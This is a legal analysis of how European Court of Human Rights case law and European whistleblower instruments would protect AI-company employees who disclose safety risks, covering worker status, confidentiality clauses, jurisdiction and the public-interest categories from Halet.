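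Some of the existing laws would not have helped an employee of a private AI company. Armenia's covered only the public sector and Belgium's only the federal public sector. Stronger laws in Georgia, Lithuania, Moldova and Romania placed the burden of proof on the employer, and Serbia's required special training for judges in whistleblower cases and offered claimants rapid interim protection.

These answers probably make the situation look better than it is, since governments were describing their own systems. The Assembly's 2019 resolution had also listed the Czech Republic, Finland and Poland among the countries with whistleblower laws, but that list included laws limited to certain fields. A country can therefore have a whistleblower law that does not cover AI risks. The evaluation identified the range of protected information and the protection of public disclosures as areas to examine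 further.

In *Ensuring better protection of whistleblowers in Europe*, a memorandum for the Assembly's legal affairs committee, Mikkonen (2024) found widespread improvement since 2014 but "very significant" gaps in many states. One of her examples of good practice was a French law of March 2022, through which Sylvain Waserman, the Assembly's previous rapporteur on whistleblowers, put the Assembly's recommendations into national law. PACE reported that she was concerned about a fast-tracked bill in Slovakia that, according to the European Chief Prosecutor, would restrict protection for several categories of people.

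Much of the recent legislation is a response to the Directive. Of the seven states without a dedicated law in 2021, four were drafting one because the Directive required it. Mikkonen describes the Directive and the recommendation as containing similar minimum standards, and many of their rules on confidentiality and retaliation are similar. But they differ on dangers that break no law. A state that protects only people who report the breaches listed in the Directive can meet its EU obligations and still fall short of Principle 2, which also covers risks to public health and safety.

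### The legal force of the recommendation

CM/Rec(2014)7 does not bind governments. According to the memorandum, each state can apply or modify the principles as it considers appropriate for its own legal system. An employee cannot sue an employer for ignoring the recommendation, and a government that never enacts it faces no penalty. EU member states, however, must enact the Directive. Only three met its deadline of December 2021, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 24 the following month. Mikkonen reports that in April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland 7 million euros, plus 40,000 euros for each further day of delay.

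The recommendation can still affect a case in Strasbourg, because the Court uses Council of Europe texts to interpret Article 10. The Court registry's case-law summary lists three judgments that refer to the recommendation's definition of a whistleblower, including *Gawlik* and *Halet*. In *Gawlik*, the Court also drew on CM/Rec(2014)7 when assessing the choice of reporting channel, and in *Bucur and Toma* it drew on Resolution 1729 when considering honest mistakes.

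This influence is visible in *Halet*, where the Grand Chamber gave the development of the European and international legal framework as one of its reasons for refining the *Guja* criteria. It also held that what matters is a person's actual working relationship, not their formal legal status. The 2014 memorandum had said this in almost the same words.

However, the Grand Chamber did not make the recommendation's definition part of its test. It classified information as revealing illegal conduct, reprehensible conduct or a matter of public controversy, with no separate category for threats to the public. An employee can therefore meet the definition and still have to explain why Article 10 protects the disclosure. In *Gawlik*, the Court referred to the recommendation repeatedly and still found no violation.

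### Texts on AI

None of the 29 principles mentions AI, but their general wording covers any technology. The Council of Europe also has an AI treaty, the 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Court can find breaches only of the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols, so a whistleblower could not bring a claim there under the AI treaty. At most, the treaty could help the Court interpret Article 10, as the 2014 recommendation already does.

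The Assembly debated AI and democracy at its June 2026 session. PACE (2026) lists three recommendations to the Committee of Ministers from that session, on media freedom in sport, transnational repression and violent pornography. The Assembly did not ask governments to protect AI whistleblowers in any of them.

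## Deciding who can rely on Article 10, and against whom

Everyone has freedom of expression under Article 10, but the Court applies the Guja criteria only to people it regards as whistleblowers. An employee of an AI developer who wants to rely on those criteria has to show that their position at work justifies it. If a private company dismissed them, they also have to show why the state should be held responsible for the dismissal.

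### What makes someone a whistleblower

In *Halet*, the Grand Chamber described the whistleblowers its case law protects as people who know something about their workplace that few others know, and who owe their employer a duty of loyalty, reserve and discretion. They also depend on the employer economically, which exposes them to retaliation.

By inside knowledge, the Court means that the employee alone knows about the problem, or shares that knowledge with only a few others. It does not say how few they must be. A researcher who tested an unreleased AI model and found that it could help someone build a weapon would probably qualify, even if the rest of the team saw the same results. An employee who passed on rumours from another department might not qualify.

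The Court drew this line in *Wojczuk v. Poland* (2021). A civil servant had sent poison-pen letters to the authorities about financial and employment problems at a state museum. He had no privileged access to the information in the letters, did not appear to be under a duty of secrecy and seemed to have suffered no repercussions at work. The Court held that this was not whistleblowing and found no violation of Article 10.

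Under *Halet*, the duty of loyalty does not require workers to subordinate themselves entirely to their employer's interests, but it is why the Court asks whether a whistleblower could have raised the problem more discreetly. The Court does not ask this of people who owe no such duty. In *Medžlis Islamske Zajednice Brčko and Others v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2017), several non-governmental organisations had made defamatory statements about a radio station's employees. Because the organisations owed the station no loyalty, the Grand Chamber did not treat them as whistleblowers, though it still expected them to verify their facts and found no violation of Article 10. Similarly, an outside researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw by using a public chatbot would not have to report it to the developer first, but could not claim a whistleblower's protection.

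Because protection depends on the actual working relationship, people who are not employees can also qualify. The Council of Europe's 2014 recommendation covers unpaid workers, and Article 4 of the Directive covers the self-employed, volunteers, trainees, shareholders, board members and people who work under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A freelance safety tester or an unpaid intern at an AI company could therefore have a good argument that Article 10 protects them as whistleblowers.

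The argument is weaker for shareholders and non-executive directors, who may not depend on the company for their living. *Petro Carbo Chem S.E. v. Romania* (2020) concerned a minority shareholder's remarks in the media about the head of Romania's main chemical company. The Court found a violation without considering whether the shareholder was a whistleblower.

### Employees who have already left

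Some employees will prefer to resign before they speak. In *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether such employees keep a whistleblower's protection. Harutyunyan had worked until October 2011 for the company that was then Armenia's only electricity supplier, most recently as head of its security and administration department. The company's website invited anyone with information about corruption to write to a special email address and promised that reports would remain anonymous and confidential.

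In March 2012, five months after he left, he sent an unsigned report to that address. He accused a senior security official of steering contracts to associates, taking kickbacks and helping to steal 300 electrical insulators for a small power station that the official owned with his brother. The company asked Harutyunyan to sign the report, and he did. The Armenian courts held that he had defamed the official "in public", because at least one other person had read the report. They ordered him to apologise and pay damages, and enforcement officers seized his flat and car for auction.

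The Court rejected the Armenian government's argument that a former employee could not be a whistleblower. It noted that both the 2014 recommendation and the Directive cover people who have left their jobs, and held that protection should not end automatically with the job. It required that the person had obtained the information while they had privileged access to it through their work, and that the harm they later suffered was a direct consequence of the disclosure. Harutyunyan had taken one allegation from the media and a former member of parliament, but the rest came mainly from his own work. The Court applied the Guja criteria and found a violation.

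A researcher who resigns from an AI company and then reveals test results they saw there could meet both conditions. The company can no longer dismiss them, but it could sue them or cancel shares it promised them. Their case would be weaker if a former colleague sent them the results after they left, because they would not have learned of the results through their own job. The judgment also leaves open whether job applicants are protected. The Directive covers information that people acquire during recruitment, while the recommendation says only that national law should "possibly" do so.

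Two other points in the judgment would help an employee in a country with weak whistleblower laws. Armenia had no such law at the time, but the Court said that Armenian judges should still have applied the Strasbourg criteria, which already existed. Harutyunyan had not expressly claimed whistleblower protection in the Armenian courts, but it was enough that his arguments covered the relevant criteria and gave the judges a chance to consider them.

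### Speech that falls outside the category

The Court also expects a whistleblower to be trying to expose something. In *Herbai v. Hungary* (2019), a private company dismissed an employee for publishing material on an external website about subjects connected with his work. He was not a whistleblower because he was not seeking to uncover wrongdoing, but the Court still found a violation of Article 10. In *Catalan v. Romania* (2018), an official at the body that studies the archives of the Securitate, the communist-era secret police, lost his job after writing a newspaper article about possible collaborators. The Court held that this was not whistleblowing either, since his remarks were not about the body's own activities, and it found no violation.

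An engineer who publishes an essay on the dangers of AI without revealing anything about their employer would probably fall into the same group. They could still invoke Article 10 if the company dismissed them, but as someone expressing an opinion.

Trade-union representatives who speak for their members can rely on Article 11, which protects freedom of association. In *Straume v. Latvia* (2022), a union representative signed a letter of complaint on behalf of air traffic controllers at a state-owned company. The Court said the letter aimed to represent the union's social and economic interests, not to make the public aware of unlawful conduct. It therefore decided the case under Article 11, read in the light of Article 10, and found a violation. If AI employees complained through a union that understaffing had left a safety team unable to do its work, their representative could rely on Article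 11 without having to qualify as a whistleblower.

The category seems to matter in practice. A summary by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights lists 15 cases as whistleblowing, and the Court found a violation in 12 of them, including one under Article 8, the right to respect for private life. The summary lists another 12 cases as not whistleblowing, and the Court found a violation in five of those, including *Straume*. The registry chose the cases as noteworthy examples, so these figures do not measure an applicant's chances. The same weakness can also count against an applicant twice, because a person with no inside knowledge is less likely to be a whistleblower and less likely to have reliable facts.

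### When the employer is a private company

Only states can be respondents in Strasbourg, but the Court has held since at least *Fuentes Bobo v. Spain* (2000) that Article 10 can also apply to employment relationships under private law. States must not punish speech themselves, and in some cases they have a positive obligation to protect it against private parties.

National courts usually carry out this obligation. If an AI company dismisses a researcher for speaking to a journalist, the researcher can challenge the dismissal before a national judge, who must weigh the researcher's freedom of expression against the company's interests. If the judge fails to do this or does it badly, the state may have breached Article 10, even though no public official had any part in the dismissal.

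The legal basis for a complaint to the Strasbourg Court depends on who acted against the employee. PwC dismissed Halet, but his complaint concerned the criminal conviction that followed, for which Luxembourg was directly responsible. In *Hrachya Harutyunyan*, both sides accepted that the defamation judgment was itself an interference by a public authority. Where a company has dismissed someone or enforced a contractual penalty and the national courts have upheld this, the Court examines the case under the state's positive obligation. The difference has limited practical effect, because in every situation the Court asks whether the national authorities struck a fair balance. It therefore mainly reviews the national judges' decisions rather than the company's conduct.

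The state's duties can also cover retaliation other than dismissal. In *Špadijer v. Montenegro* (2021), a prison guard was bullied by colleagues she had reported for indecent behaviour. The Court found that the authorities had violated Article 8 by failing to protect her. An AI employee whose colleagues harassed them after a disclosure might be able to make the same argument.

### A chemist's warning in Armenia

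The closest factual parallel to an AI researcher's disclosure is the European Court of Human Rights' *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024). Ishkhan Aghajanyan was a senior researcher at the Nairit chemical factory. A private company owned 90% of the factory's shares and the Armenian government owned 10%. The factory made rubber and, as a by-product, a lacquer that it had once exported to Russia. It could no longer find buyers, so the lacquer accumulated on the premises.

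Aghajanyan reported to management several times between 2006 and 2010 that the factory was not handling this waste properly. He and a colleague proposed turning it into anti-corrosion paint for the factory's pipes. The factory tested the idea in 2007 and recorded poor results, but he complained that the experiment had not been done correctly. In late 2009 the managing director told him to try again. Aghajanyan then reported that the head of the scientific department had threatened him with dismissal or demotion if he went ahead. In March 2010 he submitted another report, which accused management of lacking responsibility and care.

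On 22 April 2010 a local newspaper published an interview with him. He said that 1,000 tons of lacquer could catch fire at any moment and cause serious harm to people and the environment, and he blamed management's indifference. He also called the factory a zoo, said that connections mattered more there than education, and contrasted his monthly salary of 85,000 drams with the three to four million that each of the twelve deputy directors earned.

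The factory dismissed him without notice the next month. His contract barred him from publishing commercial secrets, and he had signed a declaration that he would keep his salary confidential. The factory's internal rules defined commercial secrets broadly enough to include its production capacity, the nature of its scientific work, current experiments and the storage of raw materials. Aghajanyan said he had not known of these rules until the factory produced them in court.

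He won at first, partly because the factory had given no information about any damage. An appeal court overturned that judgment, and when the case was heard again the Armenian courts upheld the dismissal. They recited the factory's definition of a commercial secret, found that the interview contained such information and concluded that he had breached his contract. According to news articles he later gave the Court, an explosion and fire occurred in August 2017 in a part of the factory where lacquer had been stored.

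Aghajanyan argued in Strasbourg that he was a whistleblower. The government replied that he had no evidence for his claims, had acted in bad faith and could not justify revealing salaries. The Court left this dispute open and considered only whether the Armenian judges had adequately protected his freedom of expression, finding unanimously in October 2024 that they had not.

In its dismissal order, the factory called his statements false, yet the courts treated the same statements as commercial secrets, and nobody explained how they could be both. The courts did not consider his repeated attempts to raise the problem internally or examine his motives. They did not weigh his duty of loyalty against the public's interest in knowing about environmental problems at a very large chemical factory. They also did not identify any harm to the factory or ask whether a lesser penalty than dismissal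 would have been enough.

These failings were enough to decide the case, so the Court did not need to rule on whether he was a whistleblower. But the questions it said the national judges should have asked closely resemble the Guja criteria: the truth of his statements, his motives, whether he could have got results from his superiors, and the damage to the factory. The Court took this list from *Goryaynova v. Ukraine* (2020), a case about a prosecutor's open letter that the registry places outside the whistleblower category. National judges may therefore have to consider much the same points even when a case does not count as whistleblowing.

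For an employee of an AI company, the useful part of the judgment is its treatment of commercial secrets. An AI company could adopt rules that make all training runs, test results and safety research confidential. After *Aghajanyan*, a court in a Convention state should not uphold a dismissal simply because the company's rules classify the information as confidential. The Court also described the interview as raising a very important matter of public interest, and did not ask whether storing the lacquer had broken any law.

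The parallel has limits. The danger at Nairit was physical, a chemist could readily explain it, and there had reportedly been similar explosions there in 2006. A warning about what an AI model might do could be harder for a judge to assess. The Court also found that the Armenian judges had not examined the case carefully enough, without saying that Aghajanyan had been right to give the interview. Another court that examined a similar disclosure carefully could therefore still uphold a dismissal.

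Commentators differ on the *Aghajanyan* judgment. Voorhoof (2024), in *European Court of Human Rights*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, treats it as adding to the case law on free speech at work and on how Article 10 applies between private parties. He groups it with *Halet*, *Herbai* and *Fuentes Bobo*, and does not discuss whether Aghajanyan was a whistleblower.

Miñarro Yanini, a Spanish labour law scholar, is more critical in *La protección de las personas trabajadoras denunciantes de riesgos medioambientales* (2025). She considers the Court's reasoning correct given its legal basis, yet calls freedom of expression "a solution, but not the appropriate one" for employees who report environmental risks. In her view, this general right does not recognise that workers deserve special protection because of their subordinate position, and it does not centre the assessment on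 the public interest that the company has harmed. She would prefer a specific right to raise an environmental alarm.

Her first objection applies better to *Aghajanyan* than to Article 10 as a whole. In *Halet*, the Grand Chamber had already based whistleblower protection on the worker's subordinate position and vulnerability. The Chamber could have used that reasoning in *Aghajanyan* but did not. Her second objection is harder to answer, because under Article 10 the public interest is always one consideration among several. She illustrates the risk with a 2003 judgment in which the majority of Spain's Constitutional Court refused to protect an employee of an explosives company. He had told the press about practices that endangered workers and the environment.

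### Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses

An employee can win an Article 10 case despite a contract that prohibits disclosure, though the contract makes the case harder. In *Matúz v. Hungary* (2014), a journalist lost his job after he published a book criticising his employer. The book breached a confidentiality clause by including extracts from unpublished interviews and internal communications. The Court treated him as a whistleblower and found a violation of Article 10, noting that he did not appear to have made any gratuitous personal attack.

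The actor Gergely Boronyák was less successful before the European Court of Human Rights in *Boronyák v. Hungary* (2024). In 2011 he had signed a contract to play a main character in a television series that a state-owned fund had commissioned from a private production company. The contract prohibited him from disclosing business information and set a penalty of 10 million forints, about 26,000 euros, for any breach. That was nearly 17 times the monthly lump sum he received on top of his fee for each episode. The company ended the contract in 2012. Two years later he told an investigative website what he had earned and that the company had not paid his severance fees. The Hungarian courts ordered him to pay the whole penalty.

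Boronyák was not an employee, but the Court considered his relationship with the company similar enough to employment for comparable principles to apply, since he owed the company some discretion and depended on it economically. Strasbourg Observers' *Legal criteria for the primacy of business confidentiality* (2024), a commentary on the judgment, treats it as important because the contract was not formally one of employment. AI companies could therefore expect courts to take confidentiality clauses seriously in their contracts with freelance testers and consultants as well.

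The Court noted that Boronyák had "voluntarily and knowingly" agreed to the clause and so waived his right to reveal the terms of his contract. It added that the Hungarian courts had not relied on his consent alone but had also considered how the clause affected free speech and the public's access to information. The public could obtain the spending figures anyway, because the bodies that managed the money were legally required to disclose them on request. The Court unanimously found no violation.

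An AI employee could distinguish this case because Boronyák did not claim to be exposing wrongdoing and the public had another way to get the information. People outside an AI company usually cannot request the results of its internal safety tests. If an employee's silence would keep a serious danger from the public altogether, the reasons for the penalty in *Boronyák* would largely not apply.

The judgment also suggests that the employee's knowledge of the restriction matters. Someone who signed a specific clause after taking legal advice will find it harder to contest the restriction than someone whose employer later posted a broad secrecy policy on an internal website. Leaving the company does not necessarily end the obligation. The Hungarian courts held that the clause still bound Boronyák after his contract ended, and the Strasbourg Court found their overall reasoning sufficient.

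A non-disparagement clause goes further than a confidentiality clause because it prohibits any criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals nothing secret. None of the cases in the registry's summary appears to concern such a clause, so its effect under Article 10 is uncertain. If the person had disclosed nothing confidential, a company could not easily justify the clause as a way to prevent "the disclosure of information received in confidence", one of the aims in the second paragraph of Article 10. It would have to rely mainly on protecting its reputation or its contractual rights, which should be a weaker argument where the criticism concerns public safety.

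Companies may offer money in return for a promise not to criticise them, for example in a severance agreement, and could then argue that the former employee freely gave up the right to speak. The reasoning in *Boronyák* gives that argument some support. However, a judge who enforced the agreement without considering the public interest would be omitting a step that the Hungarian courts took in that case. The Court could also draw on Principle 11 of the 2014 recommendation, which the drafters extended to settlement agreements.

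### Employees of US-based AI companies

Under Article 1 of the Convention, each state must secure Convention rights to everyone within its jurisdiction, which normally means everyone on its territory. Jurisdiction does not depend on the employee's nationality or where the company has its headquarters. An American who works in London for a Californian AI company is within the United Kingdom's jurisdiction, while a German who works for the same company in San Francisco is normally outside Germany's. The United States is not a party to the Convention, so nobody can complain in Strasbourg about a Californian court that upholds a dismissal there.

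*Hrachya Harutyunyan* gives some support for disregarding foreign ownership. The Court examined what the Armenian courts had done even though a Russian company owned the electricity supplier. Nobody had argued that the ownership should prevent this, so the judgment does not settle the point.

An employee's ability to rely on Article 10 therefore depends mainly on whether a court or another authority in a Convention state has made a decision against them. The table applies this test to several situations that could arise at an AI company. The answers are inferences from the general rule, not rulings.

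| Situation | State that might have to answer in Strasbourg |
|---|---|
| A researcher works in London, and a British tribunal rejects their claim against the US company's local subsidiary | United Kingdom |
| An engineer works remotely from Berlin for a US company, and a German court upholds their dismissal | Germany |
| A researcher works in San Francisco, and a US court upholds their dismissal | None |
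| A former employee moves from San Francisco to Paris, and the company sues them in a French court for breach of confidentiality | France |
| A US court orders a former London employee to pay damages, and the company asks a British court to enforce the order | United Kingdom, for the decision to enforce it |

Employment contracts at US companies may specify that the law of a US state applies or that disputes must go to a US court. Such clauses have limited effect inside the EU. Under Article 8 of the Rome I Regulation, choosing a foreign law cannot deprive employees of the mandatory protections they would otherwise have, usually those of the country where they habitually work. Under the Brussels I Regulation, employees can also generally sue a foreign employer in the EU country where they habitually work, and a clause they signed before the dispute began cannot take that option away.

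A European judge who has to apply foreign law is still acting for a Convention state. If Californian law allowed a company to dismiss someone for a disclosure that Article 10 protects, the judge could not apply that law without considering the Convention.

Arbitration clauses are more difficult, because a private arbitrator does not act for any state. The Court can examine only what national courts do in connection with the arbitration, such as refusing to hear a claim because of the clause or upholding the arbitrator's award. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept arbitration to compete professionally. The Court held that she had not freely agreed to it, so the proceedings had to meet the Convention's standards for a fair hearing. An AI researcher could argue the same if every comparable employer insisted on arbitration. But the case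 concerned Article 6, the right to a fair hearing, and the Court might not extend its reasoning to freedom of expression.

An employee may also have more than one contract. A researcher in London might work for a British subsidiary but hold shares or options in the US parent company under a separate agreement. If both companies retaliated, a British tribunal could hear the claim about the dismissal, but the dispute over the shares might have to go to a US court or arbitrator under the share agreement. Article 10 might then protect the researcher's job but not the shares, which could be worth more.

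## Deciding whether lawful conduct is of sufficient public interest

A whistleblower must also show that the public's interest in the information was strong enough to justify breaking a confidence. This is easiest when the information reveals a crime. If the employer acted lawfully, whether the interest was strong enough depends mainly on paragraphs 131 to 144 of *Halet*, in which the European Court of Human Rights sorted protected information into three categories.

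### The three categories and their weights

In free speech cases generally, the Court defines the public interest broadly. The term covers matters that affect people's well-being or the life of the community, important social issues and subjects that can cause considerable controversy (paragraph 132). Whistleblowers face a stricter test because they have broken a duty of confidentiality. Judges must consider what that duty was meant to protect, especially if the information also concerns third parties such as clients (paragraph 136).

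| Category | Paragraph of *Halet* | Weight of the public interest | Whistleblowing precedents the Grand Chamber cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful conduct | 137 | Particularly strong | *Guja*, *Bucur and Toma*, *Gawlik* |
| Legal but reprehensible conduct | 137 | Lower, but can be particularly important | *Heinisch*, *Görmüş* |
| Information that feeds a controversy over possible harm to the public interest | 138 | Lowest | None |

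The Grand Chamber ranked the categories in paragraph 140, where it said that the public interest decreases from the first to the third. In the next paragraph it added that information about lawful conduct that is "reprehensible or controversial" may "also be particularly important". The ranking is therefore better understood as a starting point than as a fixed scale. The public could have more reason to know about a dangerously understaffed nursing home than about a minor breach of accounting rules, even if only the second is illegal.

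Before *Halet* reached Strasbourg, national judges had accepted that lawful conduct could be of sufficient public interest. In 2017 the Luxembourg Court of Appeal held that an employee who reported "a serious shortcoming" could rely on the Convention even if the conduct was legal. The Grand Chamber noted this reasoning with approval.

Four of the dissenting judges called the recognition of the second category, "reprehensible acts", an innovation. Judge Kjølbro, who also dissented, treated that phrase as the current term for what the Court had called "wrongdoing" in *Guja*, and objected only to the third category. His account fits the earlier cases better, since the *Heinisch* Chamber had already protected a nurse who reported poor care without proving a crime.

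### How the Court has classified earlier cases

The Grand Chamber described the cases in the first category as involving "abuse of office", "improper conduct" or "illegal conduct or wrongdoing". They include *Gawlik*, where the doctor had only a suspicion, so the category seems to depend on what the information appears to reveal.

*Heinisch* is in the second category even though the nurse had filed a criminal complaint. The Grand Chamber called the staff shortage she described a matter of "shortcomings" in care. It considered the information vitally important because the patients were vulnerable and the nurse had wanted to prevent abuse.

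The other example in the second category concerned an article that the Turkish weekly *Nokta* published in April 2007, drawing on documents the armed forces' general staff had classified as confidential. According to *Görmüş and Others v. Turkey* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights' information note on the case, the documents revealed a system for assessing editors and journalists so that the general staff could exclude those it assumed to be "hostile". The authorities searched the magazine's offices and copied everything on its computers.

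The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 10. It held that the article could contribute to public debate, according to its press release, *Measures taken by the authorities to identify the sources for an article* (2016). In *Halet*, the Grand Chamber cited the case as an example of "questionable" and "debatable" practices by the armed forces.

*Görmüş* is a weaker precedent for employees than *Heinisch*. The six applicants were the magazine's publishing director, two editors-in-chief and three investigative journalists, none of whom had broken a duty of loyalty to the army (European Court of Human Rights, *Görmüş et autres c. Turquie*, 2016, French text). However, the Court was also concerned that the search could deter other whistleblowers in public service from reporting misconduct or controversial acts, as Dirk Voorhoof notes in a 2023 commentary for the media law blog Inforrm.

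The Grand Chamber never said which category Halet's disclosure belonged to. It accepted that the tax practices were legal in Luxembourg and agreed with the Court of Appeal that people could regard them as "alarming or scandalous", which suggests the second category. But it also emphasised the controversy over corporate tax and said the documents could help the public form an informed opinion, which is close to its description of the third.

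Judges and commentators have classified Halet's disclosure differently. Four judges, dissenting jointly, placed it in the second category and argued that the majority had no need to create a third. Judge Kjølbro objected to the majority's use of the new principle in Halet's case, which implies that he placed the disclosure in the third category. *Halet v Luxembourg: A Victory of the Unsung Heroes* (Kafteranis and Andreadakis, 2023) also places it there, stating that Halet had not reported any illegal practice or wrongdoing.

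The Court has not defined "reprehensible", but the lawful practices in these cases all harmed people outside the organisation. Elderly patients received poor care, journalists faced exclusion because of their presumed views, and other countries lost tax revenue when companies artificially shifted their profits. An employee who can identify such harm should have a better argument than one who merely finds a practice distasteful.

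### Whether the third category reaches private companies

The third category does not require proof that anyone did wrong, so it could be the easiest for an employee to use. But in paragraph 138, the European Court of Human Rights describes it as information about "the functioning of public authorities in a democratic society". The information must also spark a debate and give people a legitimate interest in judging whether it reveals harm to the public interest. The Court adds in paragraph 139 that the public, as well as parliament and the courts, must be able to scrutinise what a government does.

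The difficulty comes from paragraph 142, where the Court says that information of public interest concerns public bodies "in principle", but may "in certain cases" concern the conduct of private parties such as companies. It mentions commercial practices, the accountability of directors, non-compliance with tax obligations and the wider economic good. It does not say whether this extension to private parties applies to all three categories or only to the first two.

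On the narrow reading, paragraph 142 extends only the first two categories to companies. This fits the wording of paragraph 138 and the Court's reason for it, which does not apply to companies because they do not answer to voters. The Court also created the third category cautiously, saying that protection "could" apply, "as appropriate", to "certain information". It could easily have named companies there if it had wanted to include them.

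Halet's success still needs explaining on the narrow reading, since his employer was private. One explanation is that the four dissenters were right to place his disclosure in the second category. Another is that the tax returns revealed something about the state as well as the companies. The Grand Chamber said they shed light on Luxembourg's political choices about corporate taxation and that the country's tax policy was "directly at issue". On this view, the subject of the information matters more than who the employer is, so an employee of a private contractor could rely on the third category when revealing how a ministry awards contracts. But the Grand Chamber also said that the returns would have been relevant even if they contained nothing about the tax authorities' practice, which weakens the second explanation.

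On the broad reading, the third category also covers companies. Paragraph 142 refers to information of public interest in general, and it comes after the Court has described all three categories. When the Court ranks the categories in paragraph 140, it describes the third as a matter that sparks a debate, without mentioning public authorities. The Court also considered the economic and social position of multinational companies when it assessed Halet's disclosure.

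The four dissenters read the judgment this way. After describing the third category, they add that, according to the majority, the information may also concern private parties. Their reading is not binding, and they had a reason to describe the category broadly, since they were arguing that it went too far.

The most detailed discussion is *ECtHR GC Judgment in Halet v. Luxembourg* (Yurttagül, 2024), a case analysis by a lawyer who wrote her doctoral thesis on European whistleblower protection. She asks why the Court would word the category so restrictively only to widen it a few paragraphs later, and concludes that it likely covers private entities. She relies partly on *Heinisch* and *Gawlik*, where the employees had private-law contracts. But as she acknowledges elsewhere, their employers were public or mostly state-owned, so those cases provide little evidence about whether the category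 covers a fully private company. Her stronger argument is that in *Halet* itself, the Court considered the private companies' role in society when it assessed the public interest.

The choice of reading affects what an employee has to prove. On the narrow reading, someone at a private company who reveals lawful conduct must persuade a judge that it was reprehensible, unless the information also concerns a public authority. The company could respond that reasonable people disagree about whether it did anything wrong. On the broad reading, that disagreement would help the employee as evidence of a controversy. But the disclosure would then be in the category with the least weight, and moderate harm might be enough to defeat the claim.

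The broad reading fits the structure of the judgment better, but the issue is not settled. A later Chamber could adopt the narrow reading without contradicting the result in *Halet*, because the facts also fit the second category. An employee in this position, including one at an AI company, would be safer arguing first that the conduct was reprehensible and relying on the controversy only if that argument fails.

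### Information that matters abroad or adds to an existing debate

In paragraph 143 of *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights held that information may be of public interest beyond the country where the employee worked, whether across Europe, internationally, or to other states and their citizens. The television programme that used Halet's documents also reported that the French tax authorities were claiming arrears of EUR 198 million from one of the companies. The Grand Chamber took into account the interest of countries whose tax revenues the companies' practices could affect. A government would so find it hard to justify punishing a whistleblower by arguing that the conduct was lawful at home and harmed only people elsewhere.

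Jean-Philippe Foegle's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) contrasts this approach with a November 2022 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down a requirement to give the general public access to registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The two judgments can be reconciled because the EU court ruled on a general right of access to personal information, whereas the Strasbourg Court decided whether a state could punish one person for revealing particular documents.

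The Grand Chamber also rejected the Luxembourg Court of Appeal's requirement that the information be "essential, new and previously unknown". It reasoned that public debate is continuing in nature (paragraph 184) and that whistleblowing aims to change a situation as well as expose it (paragraph 187). Two judges had already criticised the requirement when the case was before the Chamber in 2021. Whistleblower Netzwerk, a German organisation that intervened before the Grand Chamber, argued that the requirement would make protection depend on an assessment made after the disclosure, although whistleblowers must decide beforehand whether to disclose.

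According to the four dissenters, the majority did not do justice to the Court of Appeal's reasoning. Besides considering whether the information was new, the Luxembourg judges had asked whether it contributed to the debate about tax rulings or started one about tax evasion, and had found that it did neither. The dissenters thought Halet very much wanted to take part in the Luxleaks revelations but had little to offer.

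A disclosure therefore does not have to contain new information to be protected, but new information can strengthen the case for protection. The Grand Chamber said that Halet's documents gave "fresh insight" and later called their contribution to the debate "essential". An employee who republished a document that was already public could not claim to have made such a contribution. The result in *Boronyák* also suggests that a disclosure is less valuable if the public can lawfully get the information from someone else.

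The response to a disclosure can also be evidence of the public interest. The Court of Appeal noted that after Luxleaks the European Commission had proposed measures against tax evasion and the EU had adopted a directive requiring member states to automatically exchange information about advance tax rulings. But these reforms came years after Halet handed over the documents in 2012, so he could not have relied on them when he decided to do so. A court that gave too much weight to later reforms would recreate the hindsight problem that Whistleblower Netzwerk described.

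In paragraph 144, the Grand Chamber said that the public may be interested in many subjects, but that this alone does not justify revealing confidential information about them. It had already said that the public interest does not include curiosity about other people's private lives or the wish for sensationalism. An employee who leaked a chief executive's medical records to satisfy such curiosity would not be protected, even if the press reported the story widely.

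### Whether the categories are too vague

The four joint dissenters argued that each category is less certain than the one before it. They wrote that illegality is fairly easy to identify, but that it is much harder to say which legal conduct is reprehensible. They considered the third so open that "anything can fall into this category", even a leader's health or a politician's bank assets. They argued that potential whistleblowers and prosecutors would face difficult choices without clear guidance, and that employers would be less able to trust their staff.

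The examples overstate the problem. The majority required a controversy over possible harm to the public interest, held that curiosity alone was not enough, and told judges to consider why the information was secret. A politician's bank balance would not qualify just because people wanted to know it, but evidence of a hidden conflict of interest might.

The dissenters are more persuasive when they distinguish journalists from the employees who supply their information. The majority had cited *Fressoz and Roire v. France* (1999), in which the Court protected journalists who published the tax assessments of a company's managing director. The dissenters pointed out that the case did not release anyone from a duty of professional secrecy. They also cited *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004), about a book President Mitterrand's doctor had co-written about the president's cancer. The Court held that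 France could not keep the book banned indefinitely, but stressed that this did not free doctors from medical confidentiality.

Yurttagül replies that the third category was less new than the dissenters claimed, because the Court had often treated the functioning of public authorities as a matter of public interest. She cites *Guja*, *Bucur and Toma*, *Görmüş* and *Kudeshkina v. Russia* (2009), which concerned the justice system. These cases show that the subject was familiar, but they do not establish that controversy alone can excuse an employee's breach of confidence, because the information in *Guja* and in *Bucur and Toma* also pointed to misconduct and the applicants in *Görmüş* were journalists. Yurttagül agrees with the dissenters that the Court did not need the third category to decide the case and that its wording created avoidable uncertainty. She thinks the judgment was probably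 a compromise between the judges.

The majority answered the charge of vagueness with its usual case-by-case approach, which lets judges protect people who reveal dangers that no legislator foresaw. That approach is less useful to an employee deciding whether to speak, because the judgment contains only a few examples of lawful conduct that qualified.

A rule that protected only disclosures of illegal conduct might not be much clearer for that employee. According to the first-instance judgment, which the dissenters quote, Halet said he had thought the tax arrangements were illegal. The Grand Chamber later treated them as legal. Employees often see only part of what a company is doing and may not know how the law applies to it. If protection depended on illegality, they would bear the risk of being wrong.

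The history of the case also suggests that the categories were not the main source of uncertainty. The Luxembourg Court of Appeal, the Chamber and the Grand Chamber all accepted that tax avoidance by multinationals was a matter of public interest, even though it was legal. They disagreed about how much Halet's documents added to the debate and whether that outweighed the harm, and a precise definition of "reprehensible" would not have settled either question.

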